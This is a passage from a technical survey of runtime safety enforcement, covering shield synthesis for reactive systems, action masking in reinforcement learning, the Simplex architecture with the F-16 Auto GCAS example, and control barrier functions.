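The running time is at most proportional to k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|², where |R| is the number of states in the combined automaton for the unproved properties and |V| is the number in the automaton for the proved ones. The exponential comes from step 1, since an automaton with |R| states has 2^|R| sets of states. The exponent doubles because the game can have as many edges as the square of its number of states.

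For the traffic light, |R| is 4 including the error state, and with k = 1 the game has at most 528 states. In practice, the violation monitor uses only six sets of states: H, B, F, {H, B}, {F, B} and {H, F, B}. The worst case grows quickly because |R| is a product of the properties' state counts. Ten properties with two states each can give an |R| of 1,024, and therefore 2^1,024 sets. The bound does not depend on the size of the controller.

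### Shield sizes and synthesis times

Bloem and colleagues tested a prototype on three groups of specifications, using a laptop processor. For the traffic light with all three properties, the prototype produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield had 5 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 41 logic gates.

The shield was attached to a controller with two deliberate bugs. The first bug made the controller switch directly from rg to gr if the last car left the farm road at a particular moment. The shield output rr for one tick and then let gr through. The second bug left the farm road light unchanged when an emergency vehicle approached. When this produced rg with p = 1, the shield replaced it with rr.

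The second group came from an arbiter for the AMBA bus, a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection. Under one property, once a locked burst of four transfers starts, no other access may start until the burst ends. The 1-stabilizing shield for this property had 4 latches and 77 gates. The researchers gave the arbiter a counting error that made it start the next burst too early, and the shield blocked the start. The arbiter kept counting as if the burst had begun, so it started nothing new until four more transfers could have taken place. The shield had changed a single output, but the suppressed burst never reached the bus. A small k limits how long the shield deviates, but it doesn't limit the consequences of a correction.

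The researchers then combined the arbiter's properties into larger specifications:

| Properties | States | Inputs | Outputs | Smallest k | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 242 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 | 6 | unknown | over 3,600 |
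| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 | 7 | unknown | over 3,600 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 3 | 6 | unknown | over 3,600 |

The number of states does not reliably predict the running time. Of the two specifications with 12 states, one took a tenth of a second and the other did not finish within an hour. Bloem and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in practice because critical properties are usually few and simple, but the largest specification here combines only four properties.

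The third group consisted of ten common patterns for writing specifications. Some of them require that something eventually happens, so the researchers added deadlines, which turned them into safety properties. Most of the shields were small and took less than a second to compute. The exceptions had long deadlines or complicated rules:

| Rule | Deadline in ticks | States | Time in seconds | Latches | Gates |
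|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p must occur | 256 | 259 | 33 | 18 | 134 |
| After q, p must occur before r | 12 | 14 | 5.4 | 14 | 2,901 |
| After q, p must occur before r | 14 | 16 | 38 | 15 | 6,020 |
| After q, p must occur before r | 16 | 18 | 377 | 18 | 13,140 |

For the second rule, two extra ticks doubled the size of the shield and multiplied the time by seven to ten. A violation of this rule leaves many more possible states to track than a violation of the first.

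### When no finite k exists

The search in step 5 may never end. In an appendix, Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must either output A at every tick or output B at every tick. If its first output is neither, the shield has to pick one. If the shield picks A and the system continues with B, the shield must output A forever, because changing to B would break the specification. The same problem arises if the shield picks B and the system continues with A. A single violation can therefore make the shield deviate from the system's output forever, so no k is large enough.

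The appendix also shows how to detect such cases. It replaces the safety game with a Büchi game, which a player wins by visiting certain states infinitely often. The shield wins if its recovery periods always end. A winning strategy needs no memory beyond the current state, so a recovery that visited the same state twice could repeat the loop forever. Recoveries under a winning strategy therefore never repeat a state, and since the number of states is finite, they have a maximum length, k.

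For cases where no k exists, members of the same group later proposed admissible shields, which give up the guarantee only in states where it is impossible. In a state from which the shield can guarantee recovery whatever the system does, it does so with the smallest possible k. In any other state, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the system cooperates. In the A-or-B example, the shield's correction is still a guess. The shield recovers after one tick if the system continues with the output the shield picked, and otherwise it deviates forever.

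The assumption of cooperation is reasonable for a controller with occasional faults, because such faults aren't designed to work against the shield. It is much less reasonable for a controller infected with malware, which could be designed to prolong the deviation. The shield would remain sound in both cases, because the assumption affects only how soon the shield returns control.

Even short deviations can break a property missing from the specification. Suppose the traffic controller repeats the sequence gr, gg, rr, so that the farm road has a green light only during the forbidden gg. A shield that replaces gg with rr deviates for only one tick each time, but the farm road never gets a green light. In 2017 the group published an extension that takes a list of liveness properties and builds a shield that preserves them whenever the controller satisfies them.

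### Repeated errors and total deviation

The fail-safe mode is a weakness if errors come in bursts, because after two violations in quick succession the shield may deviate for the rest of the run. In 2016, Wu, Zeng and Wang addressed this with a burst-error shield, which at every time step picks the allowed output that differs least from the controller's and has no fixed limit k.

Which shield interferes least depends on whether we count the lights it changes or the ticks in which it changes any. In the traffic example, replacing gg with rg changes one light, and replacing it with rr changes two. If the controller then outputs gr, the rg shield must change one more light, so both shields have changed two. If the controller outputs rg instead, the rg shield has changed one light and the rr shield two. The rg shield is therefore at least as good in both cases if we count lights, but the rr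 shield is at least as good if we count ticks. *Towards Responsible AI* defines a shield as minimal if, for every agent, it interferes only where every other sound shield also interferes. Such a shield is unique except for the outputs it substitutes, and the thesis suggests assigning a cost to each intervention when the substitutes matter.

A shield that considers only the current tick can choose a correction that makes more corrections necessary later. Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, describe a shield that minimises the number of changed signals over the current tick and the next H ticks, averaged over all possible input sequences. With H = 0, it is the burst-error shield. Engineers can combine this minimisation with strict limits, such as a maximum k. The paper also proposes a new limit, which allows at most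 d deviations in any period with at most e errors.

The comparison of the designs used one specification. After a signal r, a signal p must stay on until a signal q comes on, and q must come on within five ticks. The last column of the table gives the longest period for which the shield could deviate from the controller's output while the controller was meeting the specification.

| Shield | Ticks without deviation | Longest unneeded deviation |
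|---|---|---|
| No limit and no minimisation | 25% | unlimited |
| k-stabilizing, k = 3 | 60% | 3 ticks |
| k-stabilizing, k = 1 | 71% | 1 tick |
| At most one deviation per error (e = d = 1) | 75% | 0 |
| Minimises deviation at the current tick (H = 0) | 83% | 0 |
| Minimises deviation over the next ten ticks (H = 10) | 86% | 0 |

Once the shield minimised deviation, the algorithm produced the same shield for each H with or without the strict limits. Pandya and Wakankar point out that no theorem guarantees this, so an engineer who needs a firm limit should still state it.

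The small gain from looking ahead comes from ties. If r has occurred and both p and q are off, the shield must switch one of them on, and either choice changes one signal. The shield with H = 0 switches on p by a fixed preference, which leaves the requirement open, so it may have to intervene again at the next tick. The shield with H = 10 switches on q, which settles the requirement until the next r. This is sensible if q is a command, but Pandya and Wakankar suggest that q might mean that a drone has reached its target, and a shield cannot make that true by changing a signal.

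The percentages do not measure how a shield would perform on a real controller. Pandya and Wakankar drew every signal at random, including the controller's outputs, so the simulated controller made far more errors than a working one would. Both researchers call for much wider experiments.

Their tool was also faster than earlier ones. For the combination of AMBA properties 1, 2, 4 and 5, earlier tools took 3,993 seconds to produce a k-stabilizing shield and 473 seconds to produce a burst-error shield. The new tool produced its shield with H = 0 in 1.3 seconds. The comparison is only approximate, because nobody recorded the hardware used for the earlier measurements and the new shield lacks the guarantee of a k-stabilizing one.

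### Specifications over numbers

The signals in all these examples are either on or off, but engines and vehicles use numerical signals. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how an ordinary shield fails for an engine controller if we replace each comparison in the specification with an on-off signal. Let μ be the relative error in the air-to-fuel ratio. In power mode, |μ| must be below 0.2, and after a change from power to normal mode, it must be below 0.02.

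Suppose the engine has just changed to normal mode and the controller's output gives |μ| = 0.3. Both comparisons, "below 0.2" and "below 0.02", are false. The rule for normal mode requires only that "below 0.02" become true. A shield with minimal interference therefore changes only that signal, but no number is both at least 0.2 and less than 0.02. Searching for another combination at run time could take too long, because the number of attempts has no fixed limit and the shield must produce its output within the tick.

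Wu and colleagues instead exclude impossible combinations while they construct the shield. They add two automata to the game, one for combinations the controller can never output and one for corrections that no number can satisfy. The shield then outputs only combinations that have a numerical solution, and a solver finds the number at run time.

In power mode, both −0.19 and 0 satisfy the rule, but jumping between such values could disturb the engine, so Wu and colleagues add a preference for smooth signals. To save time, the shield first predicts the next value from recent ones and calls the solver only if the prediction breaks the specification. They tested the method on applications including cruise control, drone fleets and blood glucose control, and report that the shield computed corrections quickly in every case.

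*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) includes limits on change in the specification. A limit on how fast a value changes involves two consecutive states, and a limit on how fast that rate changes involves three. The obvious algorithm stores every possible history of that length. The paper's improved version stores histories one state shorter, because the candidate next state supplies the missing entry. For a system with 100 states and a rule about three consecutive states, this replaces up to a million three-state histories with up to 10,000 two-state histories. Both versions permit the same actions.

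Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, generalise the approach to specifications that combine temporal logic with arithmetic. In their main example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y. The specification has two rules:

- If x < 10, then y must be greater than 9 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 10, then y must be at most x at the same step.

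| Step | x | System's y | Allowed values of y | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | at most 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | at most 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | any | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | at least 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | only 10 | **10** |

If several values are allowed, the shield can choose the one closest to the system's output. This applies minimal interference to the size of the correction.

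Rodríguez and colleagues describe two ways to build such a shield, both of them sound. The first uses a single strategy that satisfies the specification and overrides any output that the strategy would not have chosen, even a harmless one. The second uses the entire safe region, so it interferes less but takes longer to compute. Shortcuts in translating the numbers into on-off signals can also cause unnecessary corrections. In one example, a shortcut makes the shield replace a harmless 2 with −1.

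A shield can exist for real numbers even when none exists for integers. Suppose the second rule required y to be less than x. If x is 7 and then 10, y must be greater than 9 and less than 10 at the second step. No integer fits, so no shield can enforce the specification over the integers. A system that always outputs 9.5 satisfies it over the real numbers. Such conflicts are harder to spot in a long specification, and *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) is about explaining to engineers why a shield of this kind cannot exist.

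A shield must also fit on the device that runs it. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. The paper also presents an algorithm that makes the stored shield much smaller so that it can run on an embedded device. In systems with random behaviour, the tool may miss some possible outcomes of an action because it does not yet sample the randomness systematically.

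## Masks that remove unsafe options before the choice

A mask limits the system's options but lets the system choose among them, unlike the shields in the previous section. Masks are common in reinforcement learning because many learning agents assign a number to every action before they choose one, and an enforcer can change those numbers.

### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

At each step, the agent observes the current state s, such as the drone's cell in the grid, and chooses an action a, such as flying north. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures how good the step was for the task. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the agent's total reward over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount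 factor γ between 0 and 1.

During training, a mask restricts the agent's choices both when it explores and when it takes the action that currently looks best (exploitation).

### The formula for a discrete mask

Suppose the agent has a finite list of actions. Let φ(s, a) be 1 if the enforcer has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The masked policy, as given by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is then

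π′(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all safe actions b. The formula sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

| Action | Original policy | Safe? | Unsafe action removed | Divided by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.25 |

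Action 2 is three times as likely as action 3 before and after masking, so the mask preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions.

*Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids* (2026) proves that the total variation distance between the original and masked policies, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, equals the probability the original policy gave to unsafe actions. In the example, that probability is 0.6. A policy that gave the three actions probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 would be 0.96 away from its masked version, which is also 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The two masked agents behave identically in this state, but without the mask the second would take the unsafe action 96% of the time.

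Masks became common in game-playing agents, where they remove moves that the rules don't allow. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports that the full list of actions in the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, including purchases that the player often cannot afford. A safety mask uses the same formula as a game mask, but its list of allowed actions comes from the safe-region calculation rather than directly from the rules of a game.

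### Changing the scores inside a neural network

A neural network usually produces a score for each action. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

To mask action 1, the software replaces its score with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Raising e to that power gives practically zero, so softmax divides the other two values, 3 and 1, by their sum, 4, and returns probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The result matches the formula, and the rest of the network stays the same.

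*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a ready-made tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state of a model and passes the agent a list of true and false values at each training step. Its demonstration uses a masked version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The documentation of Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a software library that includes masked PPO, warns users to test masked agents with its special evaluation functions instead of the standard ones.

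Masks are harder to apply when an action has several components. Huang and Ontañón used a strategy game in which an action consists of a unit, a type of command, a direction, a target and other details. On their largest map this gives more than three billion combinations, so the network scores each component separately and needs only about 1,200 scores. They masked only the choices of unit and target, and their agents could still produce invalid combinations of the other components.

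Separate masks can be a serious limitation for safety. Suppose a car may brake hard or turn sharply, but not both at once. A mask that covers braking and steering separately must either forbid hard braking or sharp turns altogether, or permit the dangerous combination. If the agent chooses the braking force first, the steering mask can depend on that choice.

### Masked policy gradients

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, train the network by raising the probability of actions that led to high rewards. After the agent takes action a in state s and then collects a total reward G, the method changes the network's parameters in the direction of

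G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the logarithm increases fastest. For the scores, this gives a simple rule. The score of the chosen action changes in proportion to G times 1 minus its probability, and every other score changes in proportion to −G times its own probability.

With a mask, the agent draws its action from π′, so the update must use π′ too. Huang and Ontañón call masking "naive" when the update uses π instead. The table shows both updates for the example policy when G is 1 for every action.

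| Update | Score 1 (unsafe) | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, after action 2 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Correct, after action 3 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Correct, average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive, after action 2 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Naive, after action 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Naive, average | −0.6 | +0.45 | +0.15 |

Both safe actions earn the same reward, so changing the policy can't increase the agent's reward. The correct update leaves the policy unchanged on average, but the naive update keeps lowering the unsafe action's score.

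Huang and Ontañón prove that the correct update is a policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask leaves each score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, as the standard policy gradient theorem requires. In their experiments, naive masking made the policy change far more between updates, although on most maps the agents collected at least as much reward.

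The zero in the first column also keeps the agent from learning to avoid an action in states where it is useful. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so an agent without a mask learns to avoid it there. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the score of "descend" also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not reached yet. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with every such update. With ten actions and K = 5, that is less than 0.1%. A mask prevents this because "descend" gets no update in the corridor.

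A masked agent doesn't learn where an action such as "descend" is allowed, so it may fail if it later has to work without the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the mask as well. The agent uses this prediction when the true mask is unavailable, which lowered its performance by about 2% in one comparison. This may be acceptable in a game, but a predicted mask can't guarantee safety, because a wrong prediction can let an unsafe action through.

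A learning algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes also converges with a fixed mask because, as Könighofer and colleagues explain in their 2025 article, the environment and the mask together form another Markov decision process. This argument does not apply to masks that change during training, such as those that Brorholt and colleagues recalculate from new data.

### Masked Q-learning

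Q-learning estimates values instead of adjusting probabilities directly. Q(s, a) is the total future reward, with discounting, that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′.

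The mask has to apply in three places. When the agent explores, it picks at random from the safe actions, and when it exploits, it takes the safe action with the highest value. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the maximum in the target must also run over safe actions only.

Leaving the mask out of the target calculation gives wrong values even if the agent never does anything unsafe. Suppose the reward is r = 1, the discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the next state offers one unsafe action with an estimated value of 10 and two safe ones with values of 4 and 2. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, but without the mask it is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The agent would then favor a state because of an action it can never take. The unsafe action's estimated value may be only a guess, and the agent cannot correct it by trying the action.

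*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses one set of actions for choosing and another for computing the learning target. The agent normally chooses from a small neighbourhood of safe actions, but the target uses the maximum over all safe actions. The learned values therefore reflect everything the aircraft could safely do.

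### Why continuous actions are harder

A steering angle can have any value between, say, −30 and 30 degrees, so the enforcer cannot check the options one by one. The network typically outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws an angle, rather than a separate score for each angle. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib's masked PPO does not support continuous actions.

Engineers can divide a continuous range of actions into steps, but *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) warns that this may prevent the agent from learning the best policy. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A robot arm with six joints and ten settings for each has a million possible actions.

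Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple mask for continuous actions, which rescales the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. If A is the full range and S the safe one, an action a becomes

a′ = (a − min A) · (max S − min S) / (max A − min A) + min S.

If an action has several components, the formula applies to each one separately. With a full range of −30 to 30 degrees and a safe range of −10 to 10, the mask divides every angle by three:

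| Agent's action | −30° | 0° | 6° | 15° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | −10° | 0° | 2° | 5° | 10° |

The mask changes 6 degrees to 2 even though 6 was already safe. A shield with minimal interference would leave the 6 unchanged. An agent that trains with the mask can adapt, for example by choosing 18 degrees to get 6, but the right adjustment depends on the safe range, which may change at the next step.

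Krasowski and colleagues require both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, where a box is a set that limits each component separately. The formula could map any box onto any other, but the shared centre ensures that 0 degrees still means driving straight ahead. The requirement can exclude many safe actions. If the angles from −10 to 30 are safe, the largest permitted box is −10 to 10, which excludes half of the safe range. If only the angles from 5 to 30 are safe, no such box exists.

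### Safe sets of other shapes

Boxes also work badly when the components of an action depend on each other. In a simplified drone with two rotors, for example, the sum of the thrusts makes the drone climb and the difference makes it rotate. If each thrust can range from 0 to 10 and the two may differ by at most 1, the safe actions form a diagonal band with an area of 19. The largest box that fits inside the band has an area of 1. Stolz and colleagues had this problem with a simulated two-rotor drone, where their program often could not find a suitable box.

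They therefore developed three masks for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

The ray mask shrinks actions towards the centre c of the safe set:

a′ = c + (d_S / d_A) · (a − c).

Here d_S and d_A are the distances from the centre c to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action space, measured in the direction of a. If the safe set ends 2 units from c and the action space ends 8 units from c, an action 4 units away moves to 1 unit away. Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO's update formula stays the same, so engineers can apply this mask outside the agent without changing the learning algorithm.

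The generator mask gives the agent new controls that can only produce actions in the safe set. It requires a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that consists of a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The agent chooses these numbers. For the diagonal band, the centre could be (5, 5) and the vectors (4.5, 4.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first number then controls the climb, and the second controls the rotation. The shape has an area of 18, so it covers nearly the whole band.

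The distributional mask is the closest to the discrete one. It cuts off the part of the probability distribution outside the safe set and rescales the rest. Rescaling requires an integral over the safe set, which is slower to compute than the discrete mask's sum over safe actions. In a simulated walking task with six action components, the distributional mask made the computation about 170 times slower than standard PPO, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask. Stolz and colleagues left the integral out of the gradient because they could not compute its derivative. They suggest that this shortcut, which naive masking also takes, may explain why the distributional mask learned slightly worse. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) develops this type of mask further for boxes and polytopes, which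 are convex shapes with flat sides.

Not all safe sets are convex. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges. A convex mask has to exclude one range, and Stolz and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the ray mask to star-shaped sets, which contain at least one point from which a straight line to any other point in the set stays inside it. Such a set can have dents but not gaps, so it still can't include both steering ranges.

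The choice of centre also affects the agent's behaviour. *X-Safe* (2026), a system for robot arms, uses the arm's current position as the centre, so the mask can slow a movement but not change its direction. It stops the arm only if the policy has chosen to stop, and it leaves an action unchanged if every action in that direction is safe. X-Safe corrects actions after the policy proposes them, so by the definitions used here it is closer to a shield, although the paper calls it action masking.

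### What a mask needs and a shield does not

Adding a mask requires access to the mechanism that chooses the agent's actions. Könighofer and colleagues note in the same article that PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but that masks can be hard to add to algorithms without such a version. If a manufacturer supplies a controller as a sealed unit, an engineer can attach a shield to its outputs but cannot mask its choices.

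A mask also needs a large enough set of verified actions at every step. A shield checks only the action the agent proposes and can replace an unsafe one with a single fallback action, whereas a discrete mask has to check every action. If one check takes a millisecond and the agent has 1,000 actions, the shield needs a millisecond and the mask needs a second. When the states are discrete and few enough, engineers can do these checks in advance. Krasowski and colleagues say that this is often impossible with continuous states, so the mask must run fast enough to keep up with the system.

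Sometimes nobody knows the mask in advance. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) studies how an agent can discover it efficiently by exploring. The paper argues that an agent shouldn't learn permissions the way it learns rewards, because rewards are noisy, while an action in a given state is either permitted or not. Trial and error is reasonable if a forbidden action merely has no effect, but if it causes a crash, the agent needs the mask before it starts.

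### When the mask leaves one action or none

If no action is safe, the formula for the discrete mask divides by zero. The version for neural networks may fail without warning. If the software replaces all three scores in the example with −100,000,000, the scores are equal, so softmax gives each action a probability of one third and the agent picks an unsafe action at random. Using minus infinity instead would produce an invalid result that engineers could detect.

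In theory, a mask based on the safe region always leaves at least one action if the system starts inside that region, but it can leave none if the model is wrong or a disturbance is stronger than expected. A mask that limits risk can also leave no actions when every action exceeds the limit, as in cell 4C of the drone grid.

Designers can prevent some of these cases by keeping one action always available. In the train examples of *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the controller may always brake, and braking with maximum force is the fallback. This works only if the safety proof shows that braking is safe in every state the train can reach. Otherwise, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements if possible.

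*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles empty sets in its proofs by assuming the agent may take any action in those states. This keeps the proofs valid, but engineers still have to decide what the real system should do.

If exactly one action is safe, the mask gives it a probability of 1, whatever probability the policy gave it, so the enforcer effectively controls the system in that state. The policy gradient is zero there, because 1 minus the probability of the chosen action is zero. This does little harm if it is rare, for example when a car must brake to avoid a collision. But if the verification method can confirm only one or a few actions in most states, Krasowski and colleagues warn that the agent cannot learn properly, because it has too few alternatives to compare. A shield can still work with such a method if the method can also check the actions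 the agent proposes.

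## Replacing or projecting an unsafe action

A shield can replace an unsafe action with a safe one chosen regardless of what the agent proposed, or project it onto the safe action nearest to the proposal. Suppose a robot heading for a wall proposes a speed of 5 metres per second when only speeds up to 2 are safe. Replacement might stop the robot, whereas projection would lower its speed to 2.

### Random safe actions and fallback actions

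The replacement rule, as Krasowski and colleagues give it, uses the same safety check φ as the formula for masks (1 for a verified safe action, 0 otherwise):

- execute a if φ(s, a) = 1, and
- execute ψ(s) if φ(s, a) = 0,

where the function ψ returns a verified safe action for each state. Since ψ does not depend on a, the replacement may have little to do with what the agent proposed.

One common choice for ψ is to draw a random action from those verified as safe. If a car may steer between −10 and 10 degrees and the agent proposes 12, the shield could execute −7, which is safe but turns the car the other way. The other common choice is a fallback action, such as braking, which comes from a separate controller or a person. A random draw requires the whole set of safe actions. When computing that set would take too long, Krasowski and colleagues consider a fallback the only feasible option,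 because it requires just one safe action.

A fallback usually has to run for more than one step, because a car that brakes for half a second and then speeds up again may still crash. Designers therefore need a fallback controller that can keep the system safe from the moment it takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is built around such a controller. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it keeps a plant under proper control even if the plant's advanced controller has bugs. It has three parts:

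- The complex controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it safe.
- The backup controller is usually simple enough to verify.
- The decision module determines which of the two controls the system.

The decision module relies on a set of recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as states from which the backup controller keeps the system within that set forever. The recoverable set can be smaller than the safe region. If a car's backup controller only brakes, a state in which the car could swerve around an obstacle but not stop in time is in the safe region but is not recoverable.

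*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a switching test in which the module predicts the state one step ahead under the proposed action. If that state is recoverable, the action passes. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

For example, the car described earlier travels at 20 metres per second and needs 100 metres to stop. Suppose the module runs the test every half-second, and the car covers 10 metres in that time. A lorry blocks the road 112 metres ahead, and the complex controller proposes to keep the same speed. This would leave 102 metres, enough to stop, so the module accepts the proposal. Half a second later, the same proposal would leave only 92 metres. The module rejects it, and the backup controller stops the car 2 metres short of the lorry.

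A cruder test ignores the proposed action. It shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change that could occur in one time step and switches whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. If the car's top speed is 20 metres per second, the backup controller takes over at that speed whenever the distance is below 110 metres, even if the complex controller is about to brake.

For a car that brakes in a straight line, a formula gives the recoverable states. For more complicated systems, the module can simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state. The simulated path must break no rule and end in a backup set, a small set of states in which the system can remain safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give as examples a ground vehicle at rest, an aeroplane circling in a safe place and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A simulation of a few seconds can therefore show that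 the system can stay safe indefinitely. Longer simulations make more states recoverable, but they are less accurate because of noise and errors in the model.

Such simulations let engineers use a backup controller without verifying it in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks at run time, so the backup controller can itself be a neural network. If the backup controller fails to find a safe path at some step, the system can follow the last path that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

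The module must also decide when to switch back. If it returns control as soon as the next step looks safe, the car may repeatedly brake and speed up. This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched design avoids it by keeping the backup controller active until a separate condition holds, such as the end of a fixed period or approval from an operator. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the backup controller, so that the system is stable before the complex controller resumes.

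### Automatic pull-ups on fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter jet is a Simplex design in which the human pilot acts as the complex controller. It predicts where its recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, would take the aircraft. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

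The system's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would regard as interference by having them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before the manoeuvre would come too late. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

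The first requirement is needed because a fallback action may not be safe from every state. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Fallbacks for different dangers can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a pull-up may prevent the crash but take the aircraft across the boundary. Designers can build one integrated system that accounts for both dangers, but this costs more and takes longer. Alternatively, they can have the aircraft respond to the most critical danger first and possibly break the other rule.

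A fallback that is safe under normal conditions can also fail when conditions change. If the road is so slippery that the car can slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres to stop instead of 100, so braking 102 metres from the lorry no longer prevents the collision. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that a safe switching test is limited by how engineers characterise the recoverable set.

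### Choosing the nearest safe action

Projection turns the shield's task into an optimisation problem. Given the proposed action a, the shield chooses the action ã that

- minimises dist(a, ã)
- subject to φ(s, ã) = 1.

An action that is already safe therefore passes unchanged.

The result of projection depends on how the designers measure distance. If an action combines steering and braking, they have to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as a given braking force. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a list of separate actions may have no sensible measure of distance. If a drone's chosen action is to fly north, it is unclear whether flying east or landing is the nearer alternative.

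### Control barrier functions and the wall

The shield also needs a description of the safe actions that an optimisation program can handle. Control barrier functions provide one. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state. The number is positive inside the set of states that the system must not leave, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state the system has an action for which

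dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. h can fall no faster than α(h), so it can fall quickly far from the edge but cannot fall at all on the edge. Given some technical assumptions, a system that starts inside the set and always meets this condition never leaves it. Some earlier versions of the idea did not allow h to fall anywhere, which is stricter than necessary.

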